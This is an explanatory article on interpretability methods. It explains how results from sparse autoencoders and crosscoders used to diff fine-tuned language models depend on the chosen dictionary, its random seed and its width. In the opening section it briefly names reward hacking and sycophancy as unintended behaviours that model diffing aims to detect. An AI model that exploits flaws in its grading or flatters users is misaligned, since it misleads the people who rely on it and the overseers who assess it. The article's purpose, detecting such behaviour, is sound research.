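# Measuring Model Changes in Learned Features: When the Result Depends on the Dictionary

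## What it means to measure a model's change in learned features

Model diffing is the study of what changed inside a neural network between two versions. The versions may be a language model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or two checkpoints from one training run. Steering is closely related. Researchers add a vector to the network's internal state while it runs, without changing its weights, and then look at what changed. The result is often a list of learned features that grew stronger, grew weaker or appeared for the first time. Developers want such lists because fine-tuning can introduce unintended behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives two examples: reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its grading, and sycophancy, where it flatters the user.

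Researchers usually find a network's features by training a second, smaller network, which has its own random seed, size and loss function. Any list of changed features therefore depends on both the model and the second network, and it is not obvious how much each contributed.

### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. In SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, an activation has 960 entries.

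Single entries are hard to interpret, since one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. The hope behind most of the work in this area is that concepts correspond to directions instead. On this view, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions φ:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The weight α is the strength of a concept on that token, and the dot product φᵀh approximately recovers it. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation rather than a law. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and adding a concept's direction to the activations often changes behaviour as expected. But some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than one.

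A space of 960 dimensions can hold at most 960 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably tracks far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit the extra concepts in by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, have pairwise dot products of −½. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the concepts' strengths exactly. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, as if no concept were present. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as few concepts are active at once. Superposition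 remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find important directions in data, returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Researchers who expect more concepts than that turn to a learned dictionary: a larger set of directions, of which only a few combine to rebuild any one activation. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which encodes an activation h as a vector z and decodes it back:

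z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, b and c are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. It has an activation value, which varies from token to token, and a decoder direction, which is its column of D. The number of latents is the dictionary's width. People often say "feature" for latent, but a latent is an entry in a fitted table, while the feature is the concept it is taken to stand for. In its original form the SAE minimises, averaged over a large body of text,

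‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and λ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the latents and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the latents sparser. The residual, h − ĥ, is the part of h that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

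Four sparsity mechanisms are common. A ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and pushes the remaining ones towards zero, so it underestimates the latents that stay active. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and passes a value through unchanged only when it exceeds that threshold.

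### Crosscoders, transcoders and probes

A crosscoder is a dictionary that researchers train jointly on two models (or on several layers of one model). It has one shared set of latents and a separate decoder for each model. With subscript 1 for the earlier version and 2 for the later one:

z = σ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b)

ĥ₁ = D₁z + c₁, ĥ₂ = D₂z + c₂

Latent j thus has one activation value but two decoder directions, d₁ⱼ and d₂ⱼ. If the later model doesn't use the latent, d₂ⱼ can shrink to zero during training. The usual penalty multiplies each latent's activation value by the sum of its decoder directions' lengths, though some crosscoders penalise only the activation values.

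A transcoder is a sparse replacement for an MLP layer, the part of a transformer that multiplies an activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It has the same form as an SAE but predicts the layer's output from the layer's input, so it describes a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the network.

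A probe is much simpler. Researchers collect examples with and without some property, such as French text or a refusal, and fit a direction or classifier that separates their activations. The difference between the two groups' average activations often works well enough as the direction. A probe reads one property that researchers chose in advance, so it cannot reveal a change they didn't think to look for. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues note that a linear probe can read many properties of the input even from a randomly initialised network.

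### Three ways to compare two versions

The most direct design is the frozen dictionary, in which researchers train an SAE on the earlier version of a model and apply it unchanged to the later one. Each latent is then computed the same way for both versions, so subtracting one latent vector from the other makes sense. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses this design on image-generating diffusion models after an edit meant to remove a concept. It trains the SAE on the original model alone, so the edit doesn't affect the coordinates, and a latent value from the original can be inserted directly into the edited model. The drawback is that if the later version has a direction the old dictionary lacks, the change ends up in the residual or spread over latents that fit it badly.

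Retraining the dictionary for each version avoids the poor fit but creates a matching problem. Latent 4,017 in one dictionary has no particular relation to latent 4,017 in another, so researchers have to pair latents by the similarity of their decoder directions or by the tokens on which they fire. Dictionaries trained from different seeds can differ substantially even on identical data, so some latents would fail to match even if the model had not changed. Starting the second dictionary from the first helps keep the numbering aligned. Barez and colleagues also describe a staged procedure that separates the effects of new data from those of new weights. Researchers first continue the SAE's training on the base model with fine-tuning text, then on the fine-tuned model with ordinary text, and finally on the fine-tuned model with fine-tuning text. They attribute to fine-tuning only the features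 found exclusively in the last setting.

The remaining design is joint training. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard tool for model diffing. A crosscoder needs no matching step because both models share every latent by construction. A related method trains an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two activations, h₂ − h₁. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compared the two methods on SmolLM2-360M, where the crosscoder had 30,720 latents to describe a 1,920-entry vector formed by joining two 960-entry activations. Because both models share one sparsity budget, joint training can produce latents that look exclusive to one model when they are not.

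### What researchers read off

With a dictionary, we can summarize a model's change in several ways. A few other summaries don't need a dictionary, as long as the two versions of the model share an architecture so that their activations have corresponding entries.

| Readout | How to compute it | Needs a dictionary? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents changed | Count the latents whose activation moves by more than a threshold | Yes |
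| L1 size of the change | Add up the absolute changes of all latents | Yes |
| Latent cosine similarity | Take the cosine between two latent vectors for the same token, or between paired decoder directions | Yes |
| Top-ranked latents | Sort latents by change and read the labels of the first few | Yes |
| Decoder norm ratio | Divide ‖d₁ⱼ‖ by ‖d₁ⱼ‖ + ‖d₂ⱼ‖ | Yes, a crosscoder |
| Length of the activation change | Compute ‖h₂ − h₁‖ | No |
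| Raw cosine | Take the cosine between h₁ and h₂ | No |
| Probe on the whole activation | Compare a fitted classifier's accuracy or score in the two versions | No, but it needs labels |

The decoder norm ratio is the usual readout from a crosscoder. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) defines it, a ratio near 1 marks a latent specific to the base model and a ratio near 0.5 marks shared structure. A ratio near 0 therefore marks a latent specific to the fine-tuned model, and these latents get the most attention.

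Readouts that need a dictionary are more informative because their features have names. They also rely on the easily missed assumption that a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well has found the right coordinates for them.

### Why good reconstruction does not fix the coordinates

It has not, at least not by virtue of reconstructing well. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a short proof for the linear case. Let W be a decoder whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1, and let Wᵀ be the encoder. The latents are z = Wᵀh and the reconstruction is WWᵀh. Now take any rotation Q of the latent coordinates and use W′ = WQ as the decoder instead. Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix,

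W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation identically, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But the latents change from z to z′ = Qᵀz, so every coordinate may have a different value.

A probe that can use all the latents predicts equally well after the rotation. If aᵀz predicts some property, then (Qᵀa)ᵀz′ gives exactly the same prediction on every input. A probe that can use only one latent may do worse, because the rotation can spread the information over many.

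Suppose fine-tuning shifts an activation by (1, 1) in a two-latent dictionary. If the dictionary is rotated by 45 degrees, the same shift becomes (1.41, 0).

| | Standard basis | After a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the latents | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Latents changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 size | 2 | 1.41 |
| Length | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Two researchers whose dictionaries fit the model equally well would describe the same change differently. One would report that two features moved by 1 each, and the other that a single feature moved by 1.41. Only the length of the change is the same in both reports. The rotated basis does not always give the simpler description. It turns a shift of (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), so one changed feature becomes two and the L1 size rises from 1 to 1.41.

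The discrepancy can grow with the number of coordinates. Depending on the axes, a shift of fixed length in k coordinates can have an L1 size anywhere from that length to √k times that length. With 960 coordinates, √k is about 31.

Decoder norm ratios also depend on the choice of dictionary. Suppose a crosscoder has two latents. The first has the same decoder direction, of length 1, in both models. The second has a perpendicular direction of length 1 in the fine-tuned model and length 0 in the base model, so its ratio is 0 and it looks like a new feature. If we ignore sparsity for now, we can rotate the latents by 45 degrees without changing either model's reconstructions. Each latent then has length 0.71 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned one. Both ratios are now 0.71/(0.71 + 1) = 0.41, so neither latent looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

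A pure rotation doesn't change the cosine similarity between latent vectors, because it preserves angles. Real SAEs differ from rotations in having overlapping decoder directions and a hard cutoff, which together can turn a small change in the activation into a large change in the latent vector. Suppose two latents have directions with a cosine of 0.9, and a TopK encoder scores each latent by its direction's dot product with the activation and keeps only the larger score. If the activation moves from the first direction to the second, the cosine between the old and new activations is 0.9. The latent vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the cosine between the old and new latent vectors is 0. Reports of complete turnover in the features and modest drift in the activations would both be accurate.

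### How far sparsity narrows the choice

SAEs are trained for sparsity as well as reconstruction, so two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well can still differ in training loss. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that rotation doesn't change the PCA loss, but rotating a sparse dictionary generally destroys the sparsity of its codes. In the two-latent example, a token with only one concept present has an L1 penalty of 1 in the standard basis and 1.41 in the rotated one. If most tokens are like that, the penalty favors the standard basis, and the rotated dictionary is not an equally good fit.

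But a token with both concepts has a penalty of 2 in the standard basis and 1.41 in the rotated one. The rotated dictionary therefore has the lower average penalty once the two concepts occur together on more than about 41% of the tokens that have either. (This calculation allows negative latents, as classical dictionary learning does.) An overcomplete dictionary can lower the penalty further by keeping both original directions and adding a third latent for the pair, which is one reason a wider dictionary may divide the same activations differently from a narrow one. The penalty thus depends on how often concepts occur together as well as on their directions. If fine-tuning only makes two concepts occur together more often, a retrained dictionary may rearrange its latents even though neither concept's direction in the model has changed.

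*Beyond Vintage Rotation* (2026), a paper on the statistics of factor analysis, gives a formal counterpart to this. Its example is a matrix with three true axes. Most rows load on a single axis, but another block of rows loads on the first two together and takes random values on the third. The true axes are not even a stationary point of the L1 loss, so a procedure that minimises the loss moves away from them.

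*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the classical condition for sparse codes to be unique in terms of the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2m, no activation has two different exact codes with at most m active latents each, because subtracting one code from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2m columns. This result assumes that the dictionary is given and the reconstruction is exact, but a trained SAE has to learn its dictionary and leaves a residual. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructs a dictionary that reconstructs a reasonable distribution of activations well but fails to identify the codes, and it notes that learning the dictionary adds to the possible sources of ambiguity.

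Sparsity rules out most rotations but does not guarantee a unique dictionary. How much the dictionary can still vary in practice is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models, layers and training recipes.

### Artifacts of the basis, and four separate questions

A measured result has basis dependence if it changes when researchers replace the dictionary with another that fits the activations about equally well. It is an artifact of the basis if somebody has taken it for a fact about the model. The fit matters because we learn little when a badly trained dictionary gives a different answer, whereas disagreement between two good ones means that the activations alone don't determine the answer. A basis-dependent measurement can still be true of the dictionary used to make it. In the example above, two latents in the first dictionary did move by 1, but it would be a mistake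 to conclude from this that the model changed two concepts.

A good deal of confusion comes from treating "what did fine-tuning change?" as one question when it is at least four.

The least demanding question is whether anything changed. Answering it takes no dictionary, but it does take a null, meaning the size of the measured change when nothing of interest has changed. Almost any weight update changes the activations a little, and retraining a dictionary changes its latents even if the model is untouched. A nonzero measurement is therefore informative only if it is larger than what rerunning the same fine-tune, or retraining the dictionary alone, would produce.

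The length of the activation change and the raw cosine measure how much a model changed without reference to any dictionary, while latent counts and L1 sizes depend on the choice of axes. But length weights every direction equally, even though a small change in one direction can affect the model's output more than a larger change in another. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a small component, holding a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Replacing the small component with that of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

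Determining which features changed requires a dictionary, or a probe if the concept is known beforehand, and the rotation argument applies in full. Shi and colleagues distinguish accessibility, where some decoder can read a feature's value from the activation, from identification, where researchers have recovered the direction itself. A feature can be accessible without being identified. Researchers who list changed latents by name are claiming identification, and good reconstruction is not enough to support that claim.

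None of the readouts in the table establishes whether the model's computation changed. Barez and colleagues observe that no operation in the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output, singles out particular axes. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and obtain a network with very different activations and identical behaviour. Fine-tuning is unlikely to rotate the whole stream this way, but it can rotate individual feature directions, and Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from an old one that the model now represents differently. Their example is a latent for confessing past faults that appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. This difference does not establish that the fine-tuned model uses the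 latent or that the original lacked the means to confess. To find out, researchers have to remove or add the direction in both models and measure the effect on behaviour.

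## The same dictionary trained twice with different seeds

A simple test of how much a dictionary can vary is to train it twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. The model is identical in both runs, so any difference between the two dictionaries comes from how they were fitted.

### Matching latents between two runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, since latent numbers don't carry over from one run to another. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions (the rows of E). They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were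 at least 0.7.

The main experiment used two TopK SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, trained on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, yet only 42% of latents passed the test. On Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of 131,000 latents, 30% passed. Adding seeds produced matches for some of the unmatched latents, but not most. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

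The matched cosines fall into a high cluster and a low one, so the 0.7 threshold isn't arbitrary. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose did the work, reported in an earlier blog post that this threshold excludes over 99% of the latents on which the encoder and decoder pairings disagree. The same post, however, gave the shared fraction as 53% for the same model, layer, width and number of training tokens, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

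A cosine of 0.7 is also a fairly loose match, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by 1 along a latent's direction in the first dictionary, the shift along its partner's direction may be only 0.7. A shift of 1 perpendicular to the first latent's direction measures zero along that direction but can measure 0.71 along the partner's. Two "shared" latents can therefore give noticeably different measurements of the same change.

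Latents without a counterpart can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent and tested whether the explanation predicted where the latent fired. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to something else. Shared latents had better explanations on average, but a good explanation does not show that another seed would have produced the same latent.

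### Reappearance across 96 runs

With two runs, a latent either has a counterpart or it doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained enough SAEs to estimate a probability for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active on a token. All 96 saw the same billion tokens in the same order. For latent i in a chosen run, the reappearance probability is

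p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a decoder direction at cosine ≥ 0.7 to latent i) / 95

The mean p̂ was about 0.75, but few latents were near that value. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By these definitions, roughly half the latents were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable, with some variation between experiments. As they raised the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

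Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and were more likely to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

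Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each group matters by setting some latents to zero, decoding the rest, and checking how much reconstruction quality fell. They also put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token loss. Because unstable latents fire less often, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely affected reconstruction and worsened prediction modestly, while removing the stable ones worsened both substantially more. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters only in a rare context would hardly affect them, even though a fine-tune may well target such a context.

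The stable fraction was much smaller when the same procedure was applied to a randomly initialised GPT-2, so the stability in the trained model reflects something GPT-2 learned. The automatic explanations still scored well on the random model, which is another reason not to rely on labels.

### Different latents in the same subspace

When a latent from one dictionary doesn't reappear in the other, the second dictionary may have missed its direction, or it may have covered the same region with different axes. As an example of the latter, suppose a concept has direction v, and the activation is a·v with a positive. Let u and u′ be directions perpendicular to v and to each other.

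| Dictionary | Latents used | Effect of raising a by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | v | One latent rises by 1 |
| B | ½v + 0.87u and ½v − 0.87u | Two latents rise by 1 each |
| C | ½v + 0.87u′ and ½v − 0.87u′ | Two latents rise by 1 each |

B's two latents add up to v, as do C's, so all three dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly. The cosine between A's latent and any of the others is 0.5, and between B's latents and C's it is 0.25. No pair reaches 0.7, and the three dictionaries give lists of changed latents with no entry in common. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves more generally that when a TopK SAE may use at least two latents, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct such a signal perfectly, and that two of them can have active latents arbitrarily close to perpendicular while both still span v.

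Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The r most important directions among one run's unstable latents captured nearly as much of the variance in another run's unstable latents as the other run's own top r directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run worked about as well in another.

The shared region is fairly large, though. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of the variance, so the agreement is most informative when r is small.

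A synthetic test shows that the mechanism is enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, although the runs agreed on the plane far better than chance. The researchers note that this does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

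### Sparsity mechanism and width

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. In the published version of their paper, they suggest that TopK's discontinuity may make it easier for training runs to settle in different local optima. The GPT-2 results of Gerasimov and colleagues are consistent with this difference, but also show a drawback.

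| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |

The ReLU dictionary is the most reproducible but reconstructs worst, so its residual may contain some of the change a researcher wants to measure.

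In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about TopK. They prove that two TopK dictionaries must agree, up to order and scale, if reconstruction is nearly perfect, the encoder recovers the sparse codes, and the data cover enough combinations of features. In a synthetic test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the features with a mean cosine of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. That test gave the SAE the correct width and number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out this conflict in the literature, which is still unresolved, and mention one possible cause, a difference in the number of dead latents (latents that never fire).

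The evidence on width is also mixed. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, wider SAEs agreed less across seeds, as did SAEs with more active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the share of unstable latents from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. A reproducibility figure from one layer and width therefore doesn't reliably predict the figure at another.

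### Why 30% and 75% are not directly comparable

Both headline figures estimate the chance that a latent has a counterpart in another run. (The 75% is an average probability, not the share of latents that are stable.) But the two experiments differ in almost every other way.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | MLP output | Residual stream |
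| Width | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Pairing | One-to-one | Nearest neighbour |
| Result | 30% | 75% |

The type of pairing probably explains little of the gap, because both teams tried both types and got nearly the same matches. Requiring the encoder and decoder to agree can only lower the count. Model and width matter too, since Paulo and Belrose's figure fell from 42% to 30% between Pythia and Llama under the same rule. Without an experiment that varies these factors one at a time, we can't tell how much each contributes.

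Average similarities are even harder to compare with counts. Song and colleagues report a mean matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and conclude that high consistency is attainable. If half of a dictionary's latents matched at 0.95 and the other half at 0.65, the mean would be 0.80, but only half would pass a 0.7 threshold. A paper could therefore describe the same pair of dictionaries optimistically or pessimistically, depending on which measure it reported. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this by reporting the mean, the fraction above 0.7 and the strict encoder-and-decoder count together.

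Other rules don't require a single nearest direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses optimal transport, which can match one latent to several. This is useful if a latent in one run has split in two in the other. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares how removing each latent in a pair changes the network's output. It recommends reporting both how many pairs pass that test and how many have a high cosine similarity. The output test is more relevant than cosine similarity to claims about what a latent does.

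### Agreement compared with chance

A similarity score also has to be compared with what chance would produce. Among thousands of random directions, the one nearest to a given latent will have a cosine well above zero, especially when the activations have few dimensions. With 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the nearest has a cosine of about 0.14, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be luck. With 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, it is about 0.35. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, gives a mean matched cosine of 0.35 as an example of low consistency. That value could mean weak agreement or none, depending on the size of the network and the dictionary.

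In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives this null from the statistics of random unit vectors and uses it to follow SAEs through training. On a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, ending at a cosine of 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. On Pythia-410M, a larger language model, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. This works out to a lower cosine, about 0.5, because random dictionaries of a few thousand latents score only about 0.11 in that model's 1,024 dimensions.

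*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* likewise finds that, when computing time is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of the random level. Researchers who stop training when the reconstruction error flattens may therefore get a dictionary that reconstructs activations adequately but has close to arbitrary individual latents.

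The usual quality scores may not reveal the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that had their directions or activation patterns fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs.

### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 to make dictionaries more reproducible. They require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the activations. They reported that dictionaries trained this way with different seeds were more similar at the end of training.

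Brzozowski and Chung argue that the agreement came from the starting point. Both runs began with each decoder direction set to one of the same cluster centres, so the two decoders were identical before training. They distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs with different starting points move towards each other. Only stabilization is evidence that the data favour one dictionary.

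To test this, they first gave archetypal SAEs random starting weights on Pythia-160M, so that the distance between runs began at about 0.88. This distance is one minus the cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest match in the other run, averaged over latents. After 50 million tokens it had fallen to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. They then gave ordinary TopK SAEs the shared starting point without the archetypal constraint.

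| Condition | Distance between runs, Pythia-160M | Distance between runs, DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.200 | 0.433 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.170 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.112 | 0.068 |

The shared start produced more agreement without the constraint than with it. Brzozowski and Chung also found that the public code did not subtract the mean activation. This inflates cosines because every cluster centre points partly in the same direction. On Pythia-160M, subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between different centres from 0.36 to almost zero.

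Their experiments cover one layer of one language model and a single class of images, without a search over settings. The constraint could still help elsewhere, but the original comparison cannot show that it does. Shared starting points are a concern in other work too. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed, so agreement between its dictionaries may partly reflect that choice. Continuing to train an existing SAE on a changed model also gives both dictionaries a common starting point.

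### Seeds in benchmark scores

Random seeds affect the tests of a dictionary as well as the dictionary itself. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard SAEBench tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, so all the variation in scores was noise in the tests. From the standard deviation s of the scores, Chanin calculated that two single-run scores must differ by about 3.93s to count as different at the 95% level.

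| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, top 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, top 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Targeted probe perturbation measures whether removing a concept's latents damages only that concept's probe. The smallest reliable difference in its score is nearly as large as the score itself.

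Retraining the SAE adds more variation. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics could distinguish the variants with confidence. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from latents that reappeared across many runs, and it kept nearly the same reconstruction quality. Its score for probing on one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and its automatic interpretation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. By Chanin's thresholds, the interpretation gain is probably real, but the probing gain could be noise. Those thresholds come from a different SAE, so they are only a rough guide here.

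### What this means for measuring change

Suppose a researcher reports that latent 4,017 grew stronger after fine-tuning. An SAE trained with another seed might not contain that latent, or might contain only a loose match that gives a different measurement. The more latents the researcher reports, the more likely it is that at least one won't reappear. If ten latents each had an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all ten would reappear in only about 6% of new runs. A researcher can reduce this risk by training several SAEs on the unchanged model, estimating p̂ for each reported latent, and giving most weight to the stable ones.

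Claims about subspaces depend less on the choice of dictionary. Dictionaries A, B and C above differ in which latents changed, but all three reconstruct the same shift of length 1 along v. The conclusion is less specific, though, because a subspace doesn't come with a name. Stability also doesn't prove correctness, since, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, dictionaries can be consistent with one another and still represent the model unfaithfully. Variation between fine-tuning runs and in the effects of steering has to be measured with separate repeats.

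In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained four SAEs with different seeds on PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in the IceCube detector in Antarctica. Each SAE had 1,024 latents and explained about 99.4% of the variance. The researchers identify latents by their numbers in one reference dictionary, but draw conclusions about the model only from results that replicate across the four.

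| Finding in the reference dictionary | Replication across seeds |
|---|---|
| A latent for bright events with little noise passes all controls | 3 of 4 |
| A latent for events dominated by low-quality pulses passes all controls | 1 of 4 |
| Removing the bright-event latent barely affects the predicted direction | 4 of 4 |
| Removing it raises the error that a separate uncertainty module predicts | 4 of 4 |

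The bright-event latent appeared in all four dictionaries, as number 640 in one and 754, 617 and 947 in the others. The latent for low-quality pulses passed the same controls in the reference dictionary, so with only that seed it would have looked just as well supported. Broader patterns replicated better. In every dictionary, more than 100 latents weakened steadily as the share of low-quality pulses rose, and more than 100 strengthened.

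Grouping latents did not entirely remove the dependence on the seed. Removing the whole family of latents for clean events barely changed the predicted direction in three dictionaries but moved it by about 10 degrees in the fourth, where the family happened to include a latent that the SAE needed for reconstruction in general. To compare PolarBERT before and after fine-tuning, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues used linear probes on the full activation, so the SAE seed could not affect the result. The share of variance in total light that a probe could predict fell from 99.7% to 96.0%.

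## Small and large dictionaries for the same layer

Researchers can repeat a measurement over several random seeds, but they have to choose a dictionary width. Gemma Scope offers SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents for the same layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and either is a reasonable choice. A wider dictionary generally reconstructs activations better, but it also divides them up differently.

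### Splitting and absorption

The standard demonstration has a model name the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted Gemma 2 2B with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation on the word to be spelled. For each letter, they fitted a linear probe and found the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to it. They scored both by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the true cases on which it fires). No Gemma Scope SAE matched the probes' F1.

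One reason is feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary is split among several latents in a larger one, each more specific. Even the 16,000-latent SAE at layer 0 has two latents for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens beginning with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 fires on tokens beginning with a capital L. This splitting does little harm if researchers know about both latents.

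Chanin and colleagues also found a harder-to-notice problem, which they named feature absorption. At layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it does not fire on the token "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

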